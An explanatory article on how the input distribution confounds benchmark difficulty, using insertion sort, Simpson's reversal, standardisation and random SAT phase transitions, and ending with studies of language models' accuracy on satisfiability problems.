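# How the Input Distribution Confounds Benchmark Difficulty in AI Evaluation

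## Input size, difficulty and the input distribution

A benchmark is a set of test problems, called instances or items, or a program that generates them, together with a rule for scoring the answers. Developers of AI systems average their systems' results over the items and use the average to compare systems or to follow one system's progress. Many benchmarks also grade their items by difficulty, so that readers can see where a system begins to fail. Because a problem's difficulty isn't obvious from looking at it, benchmark builders substitute something they can count. Often they use input size, such as the number of variables in a logical formula, disks in a puzzle, or tokens (the word fragments that a language model processes) in a text.

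*A System Model Generation Benchmark from Natural Language Requirements* (2025) presents SysMBench, which tests whether a language model can turn written requirements into a formal model of a system in the modelling language SysML. The paper grades the difficulty of the 151 tasks by the number of non-blank, non-comment lines in the SysML file, using five tiers that range from under 30 lines to 120 or more. It acknowledges that difficulty is subjective and calls length a "first-order signal". The two shortest tiers hold 127 tasks, and the two longest hold six each. If the six longest tasks came from an unusual field of engineering, the top tier's score would reflect the field as well as the length, and the score alone would not be enough to separate the two effects.

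The contents of each tier depend on the input distribution, which is the probability that a benchmark's generator or collection process yields each possible input. Inputs of the same size can still be distributed in many ways. A distribution parameter is any property of the distribution, other than input size, that can change the amount of computation required or the performance. One example is the ratio of clauses to variables in a random satisfiability problem, and the field of engineering might be another.

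### Worst-case and average-case cost

Computer scientists ran into this long before language models, when they tried to state how long an algorithm takes. Inputs of the same size n typically take different times, as an early algorithms lecture at the University of Edinburgh (2025) explains. Running time is therefore a function of n only once someone chooses how to summarize those times as a single number. Worst-case running time is the longest time over all inputs of size n. Average-case running time is the expected time when inputs of size n come from a stated distribution, so it depends on that distribution.

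A problem's worst-case difficulty can differ greatly from its difficulty on typical inputs. *Computational foundations of the human world* (2026) illustrates this with graph isomorphism, the problem of deciding whether two networks are the same up to relabelling. Almost all pairs of graphs are quick to test, yet nobody knows an algorithm that is fast on every pair. In *Distributional Analysis* (2020), Roughgarden warns that an algorithm designer who trusts one distribution can "overfit" the solution to it. Ignoring the distribution is also risky, because worst-case analysis can be so pessimistic that it ranks the wrong algorithm first, as Roughgarden notes in the introduction to *Beyond the Worst-Case Analysis of Algorithms* (2020).

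*Average-Case Complexity* (Bogdanov and Trevisan, 2008) defines a distributional problem as a problem paired with a distribution over its inputs, so changing the distribution formally creates a different problem. It also explains why a plain average of running times can mislead. Suppose an algorithm takes n² steps on every input of length n except one, which takes 2ⁿ. If there are 2ⁿ equally likely inputs, the exception adds about one step to the average. On a machine that squares every running time, the exception takes 4ⁿ steps and adds about 2ⁿ to the average, so the algorithm becomes exponentially slow on average even though only one input is slow. Leonid Levin's definition avoids this by requiring slower inputs to be rarer, so that the probability of taking more than T steps is at most a polynomial in n divided by a fixed power of T.

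A problem is not always easier on average than in the worst case. Levin proved that there is a distribution under which, for any problem in NP (roughly, the problems whose solutions a computer can check quickly), an algorithm that does well on average would yield one that does well in the worst case.

### Insertion sort on 1,000 items

Insertion sort illustrates how much the work can vary between inputs of the same size. It puts a list in ascending order by growing a sorted section from the left. It compares the next item with its left neighbour, swaps the two if the neighbour is larger, and repeats until the neighbour is not larger or the item reaches the front.

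Insertion sort makes 999 comparisons on 1,000 distinct items that are already in order, because each item after the first needs one comparison and stays put. When the same items are in reverse order, the second item needs one comparison, the third two, and the last 999, for a total of 1,000 × 999 / 2 = 499,500. The number of comparisons differs by a factor of 500 even though the input size is the same.

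Inversions, which are pairs of items where the earlier one is larger, account for the difference. Each step to the left removes one inversion, so the number of steps equals the number of inversions in the input. Each step requires one comparison, and each item that stops before the front requires one more, against the smaller item to its left. In *Lecture 7*, Gimel'farb works through the list 44, 13, 35, 18, 15, 10, 20, which has 14 inversions. Of the six items to insert, 13 and 10 move all the way to the front and the other four stop earlier, so the total is 18 comparisons.

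The same count gives the average for random order. If all orders are equally likely, each of the 499,500 pairs has a one-half probability of being an inversion, so the average is 249,750 inversions. The item in position i is the smallest so far with probability 1/i, so on average about 6.5 of the 999 insertions move the item to the front and about 992.5 need the last comparison. The average total is therefore about 250,700 comparisons. Gimel'farb's general formula is n(n − 1)/4 + n − Hₙ, where Hₙ is the sum 1 + 1/2 + … + 1/n.

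"Average" here means the average over uniformly random orders, and real lists are often far from random. Swapping the first item with the second, the third with the fourth and so on in a sorted list of 1,000 items creates 500 inversions, and sorting the result takes 1,498 comparisons. A reversed list of only 100 items takes 4,950. A tester who measured difficulty by length would wrongly rate the longer list as harder.

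Which property of the input matters also depends on the solver. Selection sort scans all the unsorted items for the smallest at every stage, so it makes 499,500 comparisons on 1,000 items, whatever their order. The number of inversions, which matters for insertion sort, therefore has no effect on selection sort's comparison count.

### A benchmark score as a weighted average

For a language model the quantity of interest is usually the share of correct answers. Let n be the controlled variable, the property that the benchmark varies as its measure of difficulty, and let z be a distribution parameter. The score at size n is then

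$$S(n) = \sum_z P(z \mid n)\; p(\text{correct} \mid n, z)$$

The first factor, P(z | n), is the share of items of size n that are of kind z, and it is a property of the benchmark. The second, p(correct | n, z), is the model's chance of success on items of size n and kind z. *The Flaw of Averages* (Uzunoğlu, Li and Khashabi, 2025) similarly expresses an aggregate score as a mean over subject areas, weighted by their size. *Your Benchmark Is an Empirical Measure Over Difficulty* (Sun, Yu and colleagues, 2026) does the same with z as a continuous scale of difficulty. Since both factors depend on n, a curve of S against n can bend because the model does worse on larger items of the same kind or because the larger items are of a different kind.

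Confounding occurs when z affects the score and also changes with n, so that a reader attributes z's effect to n. Suppose a tester runs insertion sort on lists of 100 items from a generator that happens to produce them in reverse order, and on lists of 1,000 items from a log already sorted by time. The number of comparisons falls from 4,950 to 999 as length rises tenfold. In epidemiology, *Causal inference and effect estimation using observational data* (Igelström, Craig and colleagues, 2022) defines confounding as bias from an uncontrolled common cause of exposure and outcome. In a benchmark, the common cause is the procedure used to build it, which determines both the size of the items and their other properties.

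A mediator, a variable on the path from cause to effect, is easy to mistake for a confounder. The number of inversions in a list, or pairs that are out of order, is a mediator for the effect of length. A random list of 1,000 items has about a hundred times as many inversions as a random list of 100, simply because it is longer. Holding the number of inversions fixed would therefore remove most of the effect of length. A tester should instead hold fixed the share of pairs that are out of order, which is about one half for random lists of any length.

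Effect modification can arise even when the benchmark holds z constant. The comparison across sizes is then fair, but its result may hold only for that value of z. For example, doubling a list from 1,000 to 2,000 items about doubles the number of comparisons insertion sort makes if the list is already in order (from 999 to 1,999), but about quadruples it if the list is in reverse order (from 499,500 to 1,999,000). A tester who tried only one of these orders would report a growth rate that is wrong for the other.

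The controlled variable may also fail to measure difficulty for the system under test. A benchmark that graded lists by inversions would produce a flat curve for selection sort, and the tester might wrongly conclude that selection sort handles hard inputs well. Sun and colleagues instead estimate difficulty from results, using item response theory. In this method from educational testing, a model's chance of solving an item depends on the model's ability minus the item's difficulty, and the analyst estimates all the abilities and difficulties together. For most of their benchmarks they used 12 models, with up to 32 attempts per item. The resulting difficulty scores track failure by construction, but they depend on which models were used and don't explain why an item is hard.

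### Familiar and unfamiliar items

Suppose a model solves 90% of small items that are familiar, meaning they resemble its training data, and 50% of small items that are not. For large items, the rates are 80% and 40%, so larger size lowers the solve rate by 10 points whether or not the item is familiar. Suppose also that the benchmark's builders took the small items from well-known collections and wrote most of the large ones from scratch, so that 80% of the small items but only 20% of the large ones are familiar. The model would then score 82% on small items and 48% on large ones, a gap of 34 points, although size alone lowers the solve rate by only 10.

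| | Familiar items | Unfamiliar items | Share familiar | Benchmark score | Score at an even mix |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Small | 90% | 50% | 80% | 82% | 70% |
| Large | 80% | 40% | 20% | 48% | 60% |

The score is 0.8 × 90 + 0.2 × 50 = 82% on the small items and 0.2 × 80 + 0.8 × 40 = 48% on the large ones. The published curve would drop by 34 points, 10 from size and 24 from the change in the mix.

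If the mix were reversed, with 20% of small items and 80% of large items familiar, the model would score 58% on small items and 72% on large ones. Large items would look easier even though the model does worse on them among both familiar and unfamiliar items. Statisticians call this Simpson's reversal. *Simpson's Bias in NLP Training* (2021) describes it for language models, where one candidate can be better in every case but worse overall.

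The last column of the table applies a remedy from the nineteenth century. Keiding and Clayton (2014), in *Standardization and Control for Confounding in Observational Studies*, trace it to January 1844, when the actuary Neison answered a paper by Chadwick that had compared districts by the average age at which people died. Neison objected that no two districts had the same mix of ages. He recalculated the figure for each district as if its population had the age structure of London. Standardisation of a benchmark replaces P(z | n) by one set of weights s(z) for every size:

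$$S^*(n) = \sum_z s(z)\; p(\text{correct} \mid n, z)$$

With half the weight on each kind of item, the scores are 70% and 60%, and the 10-point drop is due to size alone.

The same reversal can occur in real data. Keiding and Clayton reprint a table in which the Danish statistician Westergaard compared the number of doctors who died between 1815 and 1870 with the number expected from the general population's death rates. Of the doctors, 341 died. The expected number was 301 using age-adjusted rates for Denmark as a whole, which made medicine look like an unhealthy profession, but 392 using separate rates for Copenhagen, the provincial towns and the countryside, which made it look healthy. Doctors spent 80% of their years at risk in Copenhagen and the towns, where death rates were higher. Westergaard advised dividing the data until a further division no longer changes the result.

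Standardisation corrects only for a property that someone has recorded, and few benchmarks label their items as familiar or unfamiliar. It also needs items in every combination of size and familiarity, a requirement that Igelström and colleagues call positivity. If no large item were familiar, reweighting could not supply the missing 80%.

The choice of weights also matters when size lowers success by different amounts on familiar and unfamiliar items. If the model's success on large unfamiliar items were 20% instead of 40%, size would reduce success by 10 points on familiar items and 30 on unfamiliar ones. The standardised drop would then be 14 points with 80% familiar items, 20 with an even mix and 26 with 20% familiar items, and each figure is correct for its own mix. Even the original table shows effect modification if the effect is measured as a ratio of error rates, because size doubles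 the error rate on familiar items, from 10% to 20%, but raises it by only a fifth on unfamiliar ones, from 50% to 60%. Igelström and colleagues stress this dependence on the scale, and anyone claiming that a model handles size "the same" on two kinds of item needs to state which scale they are using.

### Two models on the same items

A comparison of two models that answer identical items escapes confounding by the mix, because the weights are the same for both. With models A and B the gap is

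$$D = \sum_z P(z)\,\bigl[p_A(z) - p_B(z)\bigr]$$

and a difference in the kinds of items cannot have produced it. Miller, in *Adding Error Bars to Evals* (2024), recommends making the comparison question by question, on the paired differences, and *Statistical Methods for Multiple Language Model Comparison on a Shared Evaluation* (2026) extends the approach to more than two models at once.

The gap still depends on P(z). Let A be the model above on small items, where it solves 90% of familiar items and 50% of unfamiliar ones, and let B solve 80% and 65%. A leads by 82% to 77% on a set that is 80% familiar, but B leads by 68% to 58% on one that is 20% familiar. They tie when 60% of the items are familiar. The ranking of sorting algorithms can also depend on the input distribution. Merge sort, which sorts the two halves of a list and then merges them, needs between about 4,900 and 9,000 comparisons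 for 1,000 items, whatever their order. Insertion sort needs far fewer comparisons than merge sort on lists already in order, but more than 25 times as many on random ones.

More items from the same source would not reveal such a reversal. Miller treats a benchmark's questions as a sample from a larger unseen population, and the error bars measure the uncertainty from that sampling. A narrow interval around A's five-point lead establishes that A is ahead on items of that mix. It doesn't establish which model is ahead on the mix with 20% familiar items, because that mix is a different population.

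Sun and colleagues bound how much the gap between two models can change when the mix of items changes. They place all items on a difficulty scale from 0 to 1 and measure the difference between two mixes by the Wasserstein distance, the average distance items would have to move along the scale to turn one mix into the other. The gap can change by at most this distance times the steepest slope of the gap along the scale. For A and B, suppose familiar items are at 0 and unfamiliar ones at 1, and the gap runs in a straight line from +10 to −15 points, so the slope is 25 points. Going from 80% familiar items to 20% moves 60% of the items across the full scale, so the distance is 0.6 and the bound is 15 points. The gap changed by exactly 15 points, from +5 to −10. If the gap on the mix of interest is larger than the bound, the benchmark must rank the two models correctly.

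Sun and colleagues studied 25 benchmarks and found that 10 had a distance of at least 0.10 from an even spread of difficulty. The distance was 0.164 for MATH-500, a set of mathematics problems, and 0.064 for OlympiadBench, a set of competition problems. A large distance makes a reversal possible but does not show that one occurred. An even spread is only a default, which Sun and colleagues defend for cases where nobody knows at which difficulty two models differ. They accept an uneven mix if it matches the intended use.

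Uzunoğlu and colleagues tested how changing the mix of items affects benchmark scores. They grouped the items in 19 multiple-choice benchmarks by how similarly a model responds to them, then removed items from the overrepresented groups. Accuracy stayed comparatively stable on BoolQ, a set of yes-or-no questions, but shifted substantially, and often statistically significantly, on PubMedQA, which covers biomedical research. They pruned most heavily where performance varied most across groups, so the heavier pruning may explain some of the difference.

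## Satisfiability solvers on random formulas

Satisfiability is the problem of deciding whether some assignment of true or false to a logical formula's variables makes the formula true. In 1979, an analysis by Goldberg suggested that a standard procedure for solving this problem is fast on average. In 1983, Franco and Paull traced the speed to the way the analysis generated its formulas.

A formula here is a list of clauses. Each clause joins literals with "or", and a literal is a variable or its negation, so "x₁ or not-x₂" is a clause with two literals. An assignment satisfies the formula if it makes at least one literal true in every clause. In 3-SAT, every clause has exactly three literals. Researchers translate planning and diagnosis problems into satisfiability, so a fast solver would be valuable. But 3-SAT is NP-complete, so an algorithm that was fast on every formula would yield a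 fast algorithm for every problem in NP. Few computer scientists expect such an algorithm to exist.

### The DPLL procedure

Most of the experiments described here use DPLL, a backtracking search that Davis, Logemann and Loveland published in 1962 as a revision of an earlier method by Davis and Putnam. *Finding Hard Instances of the Satisfiability Problem* (Cook and Mitchell, 1997) describes it as a recursive procedure that works on smaller and smaller formulas. Each time DPLL sets a variable, it deletes the clauses that are now true and removes the false literals from the others. If no clauses remain, the formula is satisfiable. If some clause has lost all its literals, the current assignment has failed. If a variable appears only negated or only un-negated, DPLL gives it the value that makes all those literals true (the pure-literal rule). If a clause has only one literal left, DPLL makes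 that literal true (the unit-clause rule). Otherwise it picks a variable and tries it as true, then as false if that fails.

*Testing Heuristics* (Hooker, 1995) gives an example with four clauses: "x₁ or x₂", "x₁ or not-x₂", "not-x₁ or x₂" and "not-x₁ or not-x₂". DPLL sets x₁ to true, which satisfies the first two clauses and reduces the others to "x₂" and "not-x₂". The unit-clause rule then sets x₂ to true, which empties the last clause. Setting x₁ to false fails in the same way, so the formula is unsatisfiable. DPLL makes five calls, including the initial one, and searches two branches, which are the end points of the search tree. Researchers use both counts to measure solver hardness, the work an algorithm does on an instance, because neither depends on machine speed.

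### Goldberg's result and random guessing

Goldberg used a simple distribution of formulas with n variables and m clauses, in which each clause includes each of the 2n literals independently with probability p. Cook and Mitchell report that for any constant p, Goldberg's work implies that DPLL takes average time of order mn², which is very fast for an NP-complete problem. They credit Franco and Paull (1983) with showing that the speed came from the distribution, in *Probabilistic analysis of the Davis Putnam procedure for solving the satisfiability problem*. On large formulas of this kind, a constant number of random guesses almost always finds a satisfying assignment without any search.

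A short calculation explains why. Any assignment makes n of the 2n literals true, one for each variable. It falsifies a clause only if the clause contains none of those n literals, which has probability (1 − p)ⁿ. One guess therefore satisfies all m clauses with probability

$$\bigl(1-(1-p)^n\bigr)^m$$

With n = 50, p = 0.2 and 200 clauses, a guess falsifies any given clause with probability 0.000014 and satisfies the whole formula about 99.7% of the time.

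Clause length is a confounder in this model. The average clause has 2np literals, so if p stays fixed, clauses get longer as the number of variables grows. Longer clauses are easier to satisfy. The table shows the effect for formulas with four clauses per variable. The last column gives the corresponding figure when every clause has three literals on different variables, so a guess falsifies each clause with probability 1/8.

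| Variables | Clauses | Average clause length at p = 0.2 | One guess succeeds at p = 0.2 | One guess succeeds with three literals per clause |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 40 | 4 | 1.1% | 1 in 209 |
| 20 | 80 | 8 | 40% | 1 in 44,000 |
| 50 | 200 | 20 | 99.7% | 1 in 400 billion |

At p = 0.2, guessing works better on larger formulas. A tester who plotted a solver's running time against the number of variables would see only slow growth and might credit the solver for it. With three literals per clause, guessing almost never works once formulas grow beyond a small size. For 50 variables and 213 clauses, a guess succeeds with probability (7/8)²¹³, or about 4 in 10 trillion.

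Choosing a smaller p does not make the model much harder. *Probabilistic Analysis of Algorithms for NP-complete Problems* (Franco, 1984) reported that two crude algorithms together solve nearly every formula for all but a vanishingly small range of p. One algorithm guesses assignments until one works, and the other looks for an empty clause, which no assignment can satisfy. With 50 variables and 200 clauses, a guess succeeds about half the time at p = 0.106, and more than half of the formulas contain an empty clause at p = 0.053. Neither algorithm works when clauses have a fixed length and the number of clauses per variable stays constant. Franco thought results for fixed-length clauses were probably more meaningful.

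Researchers in constraint satisfaction, which generalises satisfiability to variables with more than two values, later ran into a similar problem. *Problems with Random Problems* counts more than 40 papers over five years that used four random generators, Models A to D. In 1997 Achlioptas and colleagues showed that almost all problems from these generators become trivial as the problems grow. At typical problem sizes, however, the flaw affected only a few of the experiments.

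### Clause density and the phase transition

Formulas of the same size and clause length can still differ in clause density, the number of clauses divided by the number of variables. Franco noted in 1984 that random formulas are hardest when about half of them have a solution. In *Hard and Easy Distributions of SAT Problems*, Mitchell, Selman and Levesque (1992) ran large-scale experiments to find distributions and parameter values that produce hard formulas. They used random 3-SAT, in which a generator picks each clause uniformly from all possible clauses on three different variables.

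Cook and Mitchell plot the median number of DPLL calls against clause density for formulas with 50 variables. DPLL solves most formulas quickly when the density is below 3. The median then rises steeply to a peak near 4.3 and falls again, although formulas with densities above 6 remain moderately harder than those below 3. Over the same range, the share of satisfiable formulas drops from nearly 100% to nearly 0%, passing 50% close to the peak. This drop becomes steeper as the number of variables grows, and researchers call it a phase transition, by analogy with physics.

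Gent and Walsh, in *The SAT Phase Transition*, attribute this easy-hard-easy pattern to how tightly the clauses constrain the variables. A solver can quickly find a satisfying assignment at low density because few constraints rule assignments out. At high density, the many constraints soon lead to contradictions. Between these extremes, near the transition, a solver may make many choices before it reaches a contradiction caused by an early one. The number of clauses is therefore a poor measure of difficulty. For DPLL, a 50-variable formula with 300 clauses is typically much easier than one with 215.

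Density also affects how quickly the work grows with formula size. Cook and Mitchell report that Crawford and Auton found that the average work done by a highly refined DPLL solver grew roughly as 2^(n/19.5) near the transition and 2^(n/68) at higher densities, where n is the number of variables. At those rates, going from 100 to 400 variables multiplies the work by about 43,000 near the transition but only by about 21 at higher densities.

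The formulas above the transition are easy only compared with others of the same size. *On the Complexity of Unsatisfiability Proofs for Random k-CNF Formulas*, by Beame, Karp and colleagues, proved that difficulty declines gradually above the transition, with no isolated point of hardness at the transition itself. For a version of DPLL that always takes the variables in the same order, the paper showed that the logarithm of the running time is proportional to n divided by the clause density, up to constant factors. Doubling the density therefore roughly halves the exponent, but the running time still grows exponentially with n at any fixed density above the transition.

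Many researchers had tested solvers on easy formulas before they knew about this pattern. Cook and Mitchell found that most published experiments on formulas with random clause lengths used densities in the easy region, and so were a poor test of the algorithms. Solvers could consistently solve some formulas with thousands of variables and tens of thousands of clauses after only two or three backtracks. On random 3-SAT near the transition, DPLL and its variants were hopelessly slow on many formulas with much more than 400 variables. The number of variables a solver could handle was therefore a misleading measure of its ability.

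A formula that is hard for DPLL may still be easy for another solver. WalkSAT starts from a random assignment and repeatedly changes the value of one variable in a false clause. In results that Cook and Mitchell cite, it solved about half of a set of random formulas with 2,000 variables and 8,480 clauses, taking about an hour per formula on average. Only about half of such formulas should be satisfiable, so WalkSAT probably solved most of the satisfiable ones. But it cannot prove that a formula has no solution, so it cannot fully replace DPLL.

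The density at which running time begins to grow exponentially also seems to depend on the solver. Vardi and co-workers tested three complete solvers, which can also prove a formula unsatisfiable. They found that median running time changes from polynomial to exponential growth in the number of variables at a density that differed between solvers. Si, Li and colleagues (2019), in *Prioritized Unit Propagation with Periodic Resetting is (Almost) All You Need*, raised a related doubt about formulas meant to be hard, since a basic prototype of their simple algorithm would have ranked second on the random tracks of the 2017 and 2018 SAT competitions.

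### Rare hard formulas in the easy region

The easy-hard-easy curve shows median difficulty, which a few extreme formulas barely affect. Gent and Walsh (1994) studied those extremes in *Easy problems are sometimes hard*. They used a version of the constant-probability model that discards clauses with fewer than two literals and lowers p as the number of variables grows, so that the average clause length stays nearly constant. They generated 1,000 formulas at each clause density and recorded how many branches DPLL searched. For random 3-SAT, they used 100,000 formulas at each density and a simpler DPLL without the pure-literal rule.

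| Formulas | Variables | Most branches in the easy region | Most branches where the median peaks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Constant probability | 100 | 9,471 (density 2.6) | 623 (density 4.0) |
| Constant probability | 150 | 981,018 (density 2.6) | 8,982 (density 3.8) |
| Random 3-SAT | 50 | 98,996 (density 2.0) | 1,238 (density 4.5) |

In each row, the hardest formula came from a region where more than 99% of the formulas were satisfiable and most were easy. At 100 variables and density 2.6, the median was at most 2 branches, but the hardest formula alone raised the mean of 1,000 formulas by about 9.5 branches. Ranking two densities by mean difficulty can therefore give the opposite order from ranking them by median. If such a formula turns up once in 1,000, a tester who generates 100 formulas has about a 10% chance of seeing one.

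Gent and Walsh then examined a satisfiable 100-variable formula on which the simpler DPLL had spent about a week searching more than 350 million branches. DPLL with the pure-literal rule needed no more than 9,471 branches on the same formula. They shuffled the order of the clauses and literals, renamed the variables and randomly swapped variables with their negations. These changes leave the logical problem the same, yet the simpler DPLL solved more than half of the shuffled versions on its first branch. In the original version, its first choice had led to an unsatisfiable subproblem, where it spent all but one of its branches. Two branches were enough to prove that this subproblem had no solution, but the solver rarely found so short a proof.

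This result makes it hard to treat extreme difficulty as a property of the formula alone. A better rule for choosing variables also helps, but Gent and Walsh found that it did not remove the extremes. With such a rule and 250 variables, the worst formula in the easy region still took 907,614 branches, compared with 576 where the median peaked. Cook and Mitchell, however, note that improved backtracking methods seem able to handle these cases.

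### Different formulas at the same clause density

Clause density predicts difficulty well within random 3-SAT, but other distributions behave differently at the same density. One example, from Gent and Walsh's work on the phase transition, is 2-4-4-SAT, in which a clause has two literals with probability 1/3 and four with probability 2/3. A random assignment falsifies a two-literal clause with probability 1/4 and a four-literal clause with probability 1/16, so the average over clauses is 1/8, as in 3-SAT. With the same numbers of variables and clauses, the two distributions therefore have the same expected number of solutions.

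The transition nevertheless occurs at a density of about 2.7 in 2-4-4-SAT and about 4.2 in 3-SAT. At a density of 3, 2-4-4-SAT has one two-literal clause per variable, and above that density the two-literal clauses alone are enough to make large formulas unsatisfiable. The spread of difficulty also differs. The median for 75 variables never exceeded 4 branches, but the hardest formulas with mixed clause lengths can be orders of magnitude harder than the hardest with a fixed length. At 300 variables, one of the fastest DPLL solvers then available needed fewer than 100 branches on almost every formula but more than 3 million on one.

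Clause length is not the only property that affects difficulty. Cook and Mitchell describe experiments in which Bayardo and Schrag kept three literals per clause but made every literal occur equally often. The transition moved from a density of about 4.3 to about 3.6, and the formulas there were significantly harder for DPLL than ordinary random 3-SAT formulas at their own transition.

The pattern of negations can make an even larger difference. A Horn clause has at most one un-negated variable, and an algorithm can solve any formula made only of Horn clauses in linear time, whatever its density. Half of all possible three-literal clauses are Horn clauses, so a random formula with 215 clauses contains only Horn clauses with probability 2⁻²¹⁵, or about 1 in 5 × 10⁶⁴. No realistic experiment on random 3-SAT would include such a formula, but one could easily arise from a practical problem.

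Low density does not guarantee an easy formula either. Cook and Mitchell propose formulas that encode the recovery of two prime numbers from their product. The variables are the bits of the primes and the outputs of the gates in a multiplication circuit, and at most four clauses describe each gate. Even with the extra clauses that fix the product, the density stays below 4, a range in which large random 3-SAT formulas are almost always satisfiable. A solver that was fast on these formulas could also factor large numbers quickly, which computer scientists believe is difficult.

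Hooker wrote in 1995 that practical problems with the same ratio of clauses to variables "vary wildly in difficulty". He gave no measurements, but Horn formulas and factoring formulas show that such variation is possible. He also explained why experiments on random formulas can hide it. Nearly all random formulas at the critical density are hard, so an experimenter may conclude that only density affects difficulty, when the generator has almost never produced the other structures that affect it.

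### Hooker's factorial design

Hooker argues that using practical problems instead of random ones would not solve this. Researchers usually publish new test problems together with an algorithm that does well on them, so problems that existing algorithms can solve are more likely to become benchmarks. A new algorithm with different strengths then does poorly on those benchmarks, and its inventor is less likely to publish it. Practical problems also differ in so many ways that it is rarely clear why one is harder than another.

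Hooker instead recommends controlled experiments, in particular a factorial design. The experimenter lists the factors that might affect performance, such as size, density, whether a solution exists and how close a formula is to Horn form. Each factor has several levels, which can be numbers or kinds of structure. For each combination of levels, called a cell, the experimenter generates a sizeable set of problems and measures the average performance. For example, sizes of 50, 100 and 150 variables, densities of 3, 4.3 and 6, and clauses of fixed or mixed length give 3 × 3 × 2 = 18 cells, which require 1,800 formulas at 100 per cell.

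The experimenter can then estimate the effect of size by comparing cells with the same density and clause-length rule, so neither factor can confound the comparison. Statistical methods such as analysis of variance can test whether the differences are larger than chance would produce, and can also test for interactions (another name for effect modification). Crawford and Auton found different growth rates at different densities, which is an interaction between size and density. Averaging over all densities would conceal it.

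Some cells are difficult to fill. At 50 variables and density 6, the expected number of solutions to a random 3-SAT formula is 2⁵⁰ × (7/8)³⁰⁰, or about 0.0045, so fewer than 1 in 200 formulas is satisfiable. An experimenter who needs 100 satisfiable formulas would have to generate and test more than 20,000. A quicker method is to choose an assignment first and reject every clause that it falsifies. This guarantees a solution but favours formulas with many solutions, so the satisfiable and unsatisfiable cells would differ in more than satisfiability.

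Hooker applies the same principle to the solvers. Competing programs usually differ in many ways, so a race between them does not reveal which feature made the winner faster. He describes a study of DPLL solvers that differed only in their rule for choosing the next variable. One hypothesis was that good rules make the remaining subproblem more likely to be satisfiable, and another was that they simplify it as much as possible. The experiments refuted predictions from the first hypothesis and were consistent with those from the second. The researchers deliberately left out other features that would have obscured the comparison, so their solvers were slower than the best published ones.

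A factorial design only covers factors that the experimenter has thought of, and the number of cells grows quickly, with six factors at three levels each making 729 cells. Kate Smith-Miles and colleagues later developed instance space analysis, which can start from an existing test set. The analyst computes many features of each instance, records how well each algorithm performs on it, and projects the instances onto a two-dimensional map, chosen so that features and performance change as steadily as possible across it. The map shows where each algorithm does well and where the test set has few or no instances, and the analyst can try to generate new instances to fill those gaps. The result depends on which features the analyst measures. If two features always change together in the test set, the map cannot separate their effects until someone adds instances in which they differ.

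## Language models on satisfiability problems

A language model can attempt a satisfiability problem directly from a prompt that states the formula as a list of clauses or as a story with the same logic. In the decision version, the model only has to state whether the formula is satisfiable. In the search version, it must also give a satisfying assignment if one exists. A program can check an assignment by going through the clauses once, but there is usually no such short check for the answer "unsatisfiable".

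Benchmark builders often rate the difficulty of these problems by size. *SATBench* (Wei, Wu and colleagues), for example, adjusts the difficulty of its 2,100 logic puzzles by changing the number of clauses. Clause density predicts difficulty for DPLL better than the number of clauses does, but a language model may not work like DPLL. The model's accuracy could depend on size, density, how hard the problem is for a solver, or something that doesn't affect a solver's work, such as how often the correct answer is "satisfiable".

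### Accuracy near the phase transition

*Have Large Language Models Learned to Reason?* (Hazra, Venturato and colleagues, 2025) tests language models for the easy-hard-easy pattern on about 5,000 random 3-SAT formulas with up to 10 variables and densities from 1 to 11. In one format, each variable is a dish and each clause is a diner. A diner who likes nachos and ratatouille and dislikes pie accepts any order that includes nachos, includes ratatouille or leaves out pie. The model lists the dishes to order and the dishes to leave out, or returns two empty lists if no order suits everyone.

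On the search version, GPT-4o, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, Gemini 2.0 Flash and DeepSeek V3 had high accuracy at low and high densities but only about 10% in the hard region around the transition. DeepSeek R1, which was trained to write out long reasoning before answering, did better in the hard region than the others did in the easy ones. Hazra and colleagues conclude that a problem's inherent hardness explains the failures better than its size or reasoning depth alone.

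However, the number of solutions also changes with density. A random three-literal clause rules out one assignment in eight, and 10 variables have 1,024 assignments. A formula with 20 clauses therefore has about 71 solutions on average, one with 43 clauses has about 3.3, and one with 80 clauses has about 0.02. A model that, without searching, guessed an assignment for short formulas and returned empty lists for long ones would do well at both ends and badly in the middle. Hazra and colleagues themselves suggest that models may associate long inputs with unsatisfiability. Even at the transition, a computer can easily solve formulas of this size by trying all 1,024 assignments.

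The study includes a more direct test of whether the number of solutions affects accuracy. A formula's satisfiability ratio is the fraction of its 2ⁿ possible assignments that satisfy it. Among satisfiable formulas, every model except R1 was more accurate when the ratio was higher, within both the easy and hard regions. R1's accuracy was about the same at every ratio. For the other models, the number of solutions seems to affect accuracy even within a region, although density still varies somewhat within each one.

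Results on 2-SAT, where every clause has two literals, are also evidence against the amount of search as the explanation. An algorithm can solve 2-SAT in linear time at any density, yet most models' accuracy dipped near a density of 1, the transition for random 2-SAT. R1 was nearly perfect on these formulas. GPT-4 Turbo's accuracy approached 100% at every density when it only had to translate the menu puzzles into clauses for a conventional solver, so reading the puzzles was not the obstacle for that model.

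### Models that answer "satisfiable" too often

Zhang, Chen and Chen (2026), in *Satisfiability Solving with LLMs*, ran a similar test on larger formulas. They generated 320 random 3-SAT formulas with 75 variables at each of five densities from 3.5 to 5.5. Most of the models called nearly all of them satisfiable, whatever the density. Their accuracy was close to 100% at a density of 3.5, where almost every formula is satisfiable, and close to zero at densities of 5 and above, where almost none are. A program that always printed "satisfiable" would produce the same curve. Only GPT-5 called steadily fewer formulas satisfiable as density rose, though the share it called satisfiable fell later and more gradually than the true share.

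The correct answer is a confounder in this experiment because it changes with density and affects the score of any model that prefers one answer. The result also conflicts with that of Hazra and colleagues, whose models did well at high densities. Solver hardness falls above the transition in both experiments, so it cannot explain why accuracy recovered in one and collapsed in the other. Different default answers could explain this if models tended to return empty lists for long menu puzzles and to answer "satisfiable" for 75-variable formulas. The two studies also differed in formula size, prompts and most of their models, so the reason for any such difference in defaults is unclear.

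The preference for "satisfiable" also appears in *The Tell-Tale Trace* (2026). On the paper's hardest problems, Llama3-70B was right on 53% of satisfiable formulas but only 16% of unsatisfiable ones, and it called 80% of the unsatisfiable ones satisfiable.

Zhang and colleagues next tested the effect of size, using only unsatisfiable formulas with densities between 3.5 and 4.0. They varied the number of variables from 5 to 140, with 70 formulas at each size. The share that models correctly called unsatisfiable fell as formulas grew, with sharp drops from 25 variables on. Reasoning models such as GPT-5 and o1 did better than the rest but also declined. Size may not be the only cause, because unsatisfiable formulas at these densities become rarer as the number of variables grows. The larger formulas are therefore a more unusual selection and may differ from the smaller ones in other ways.

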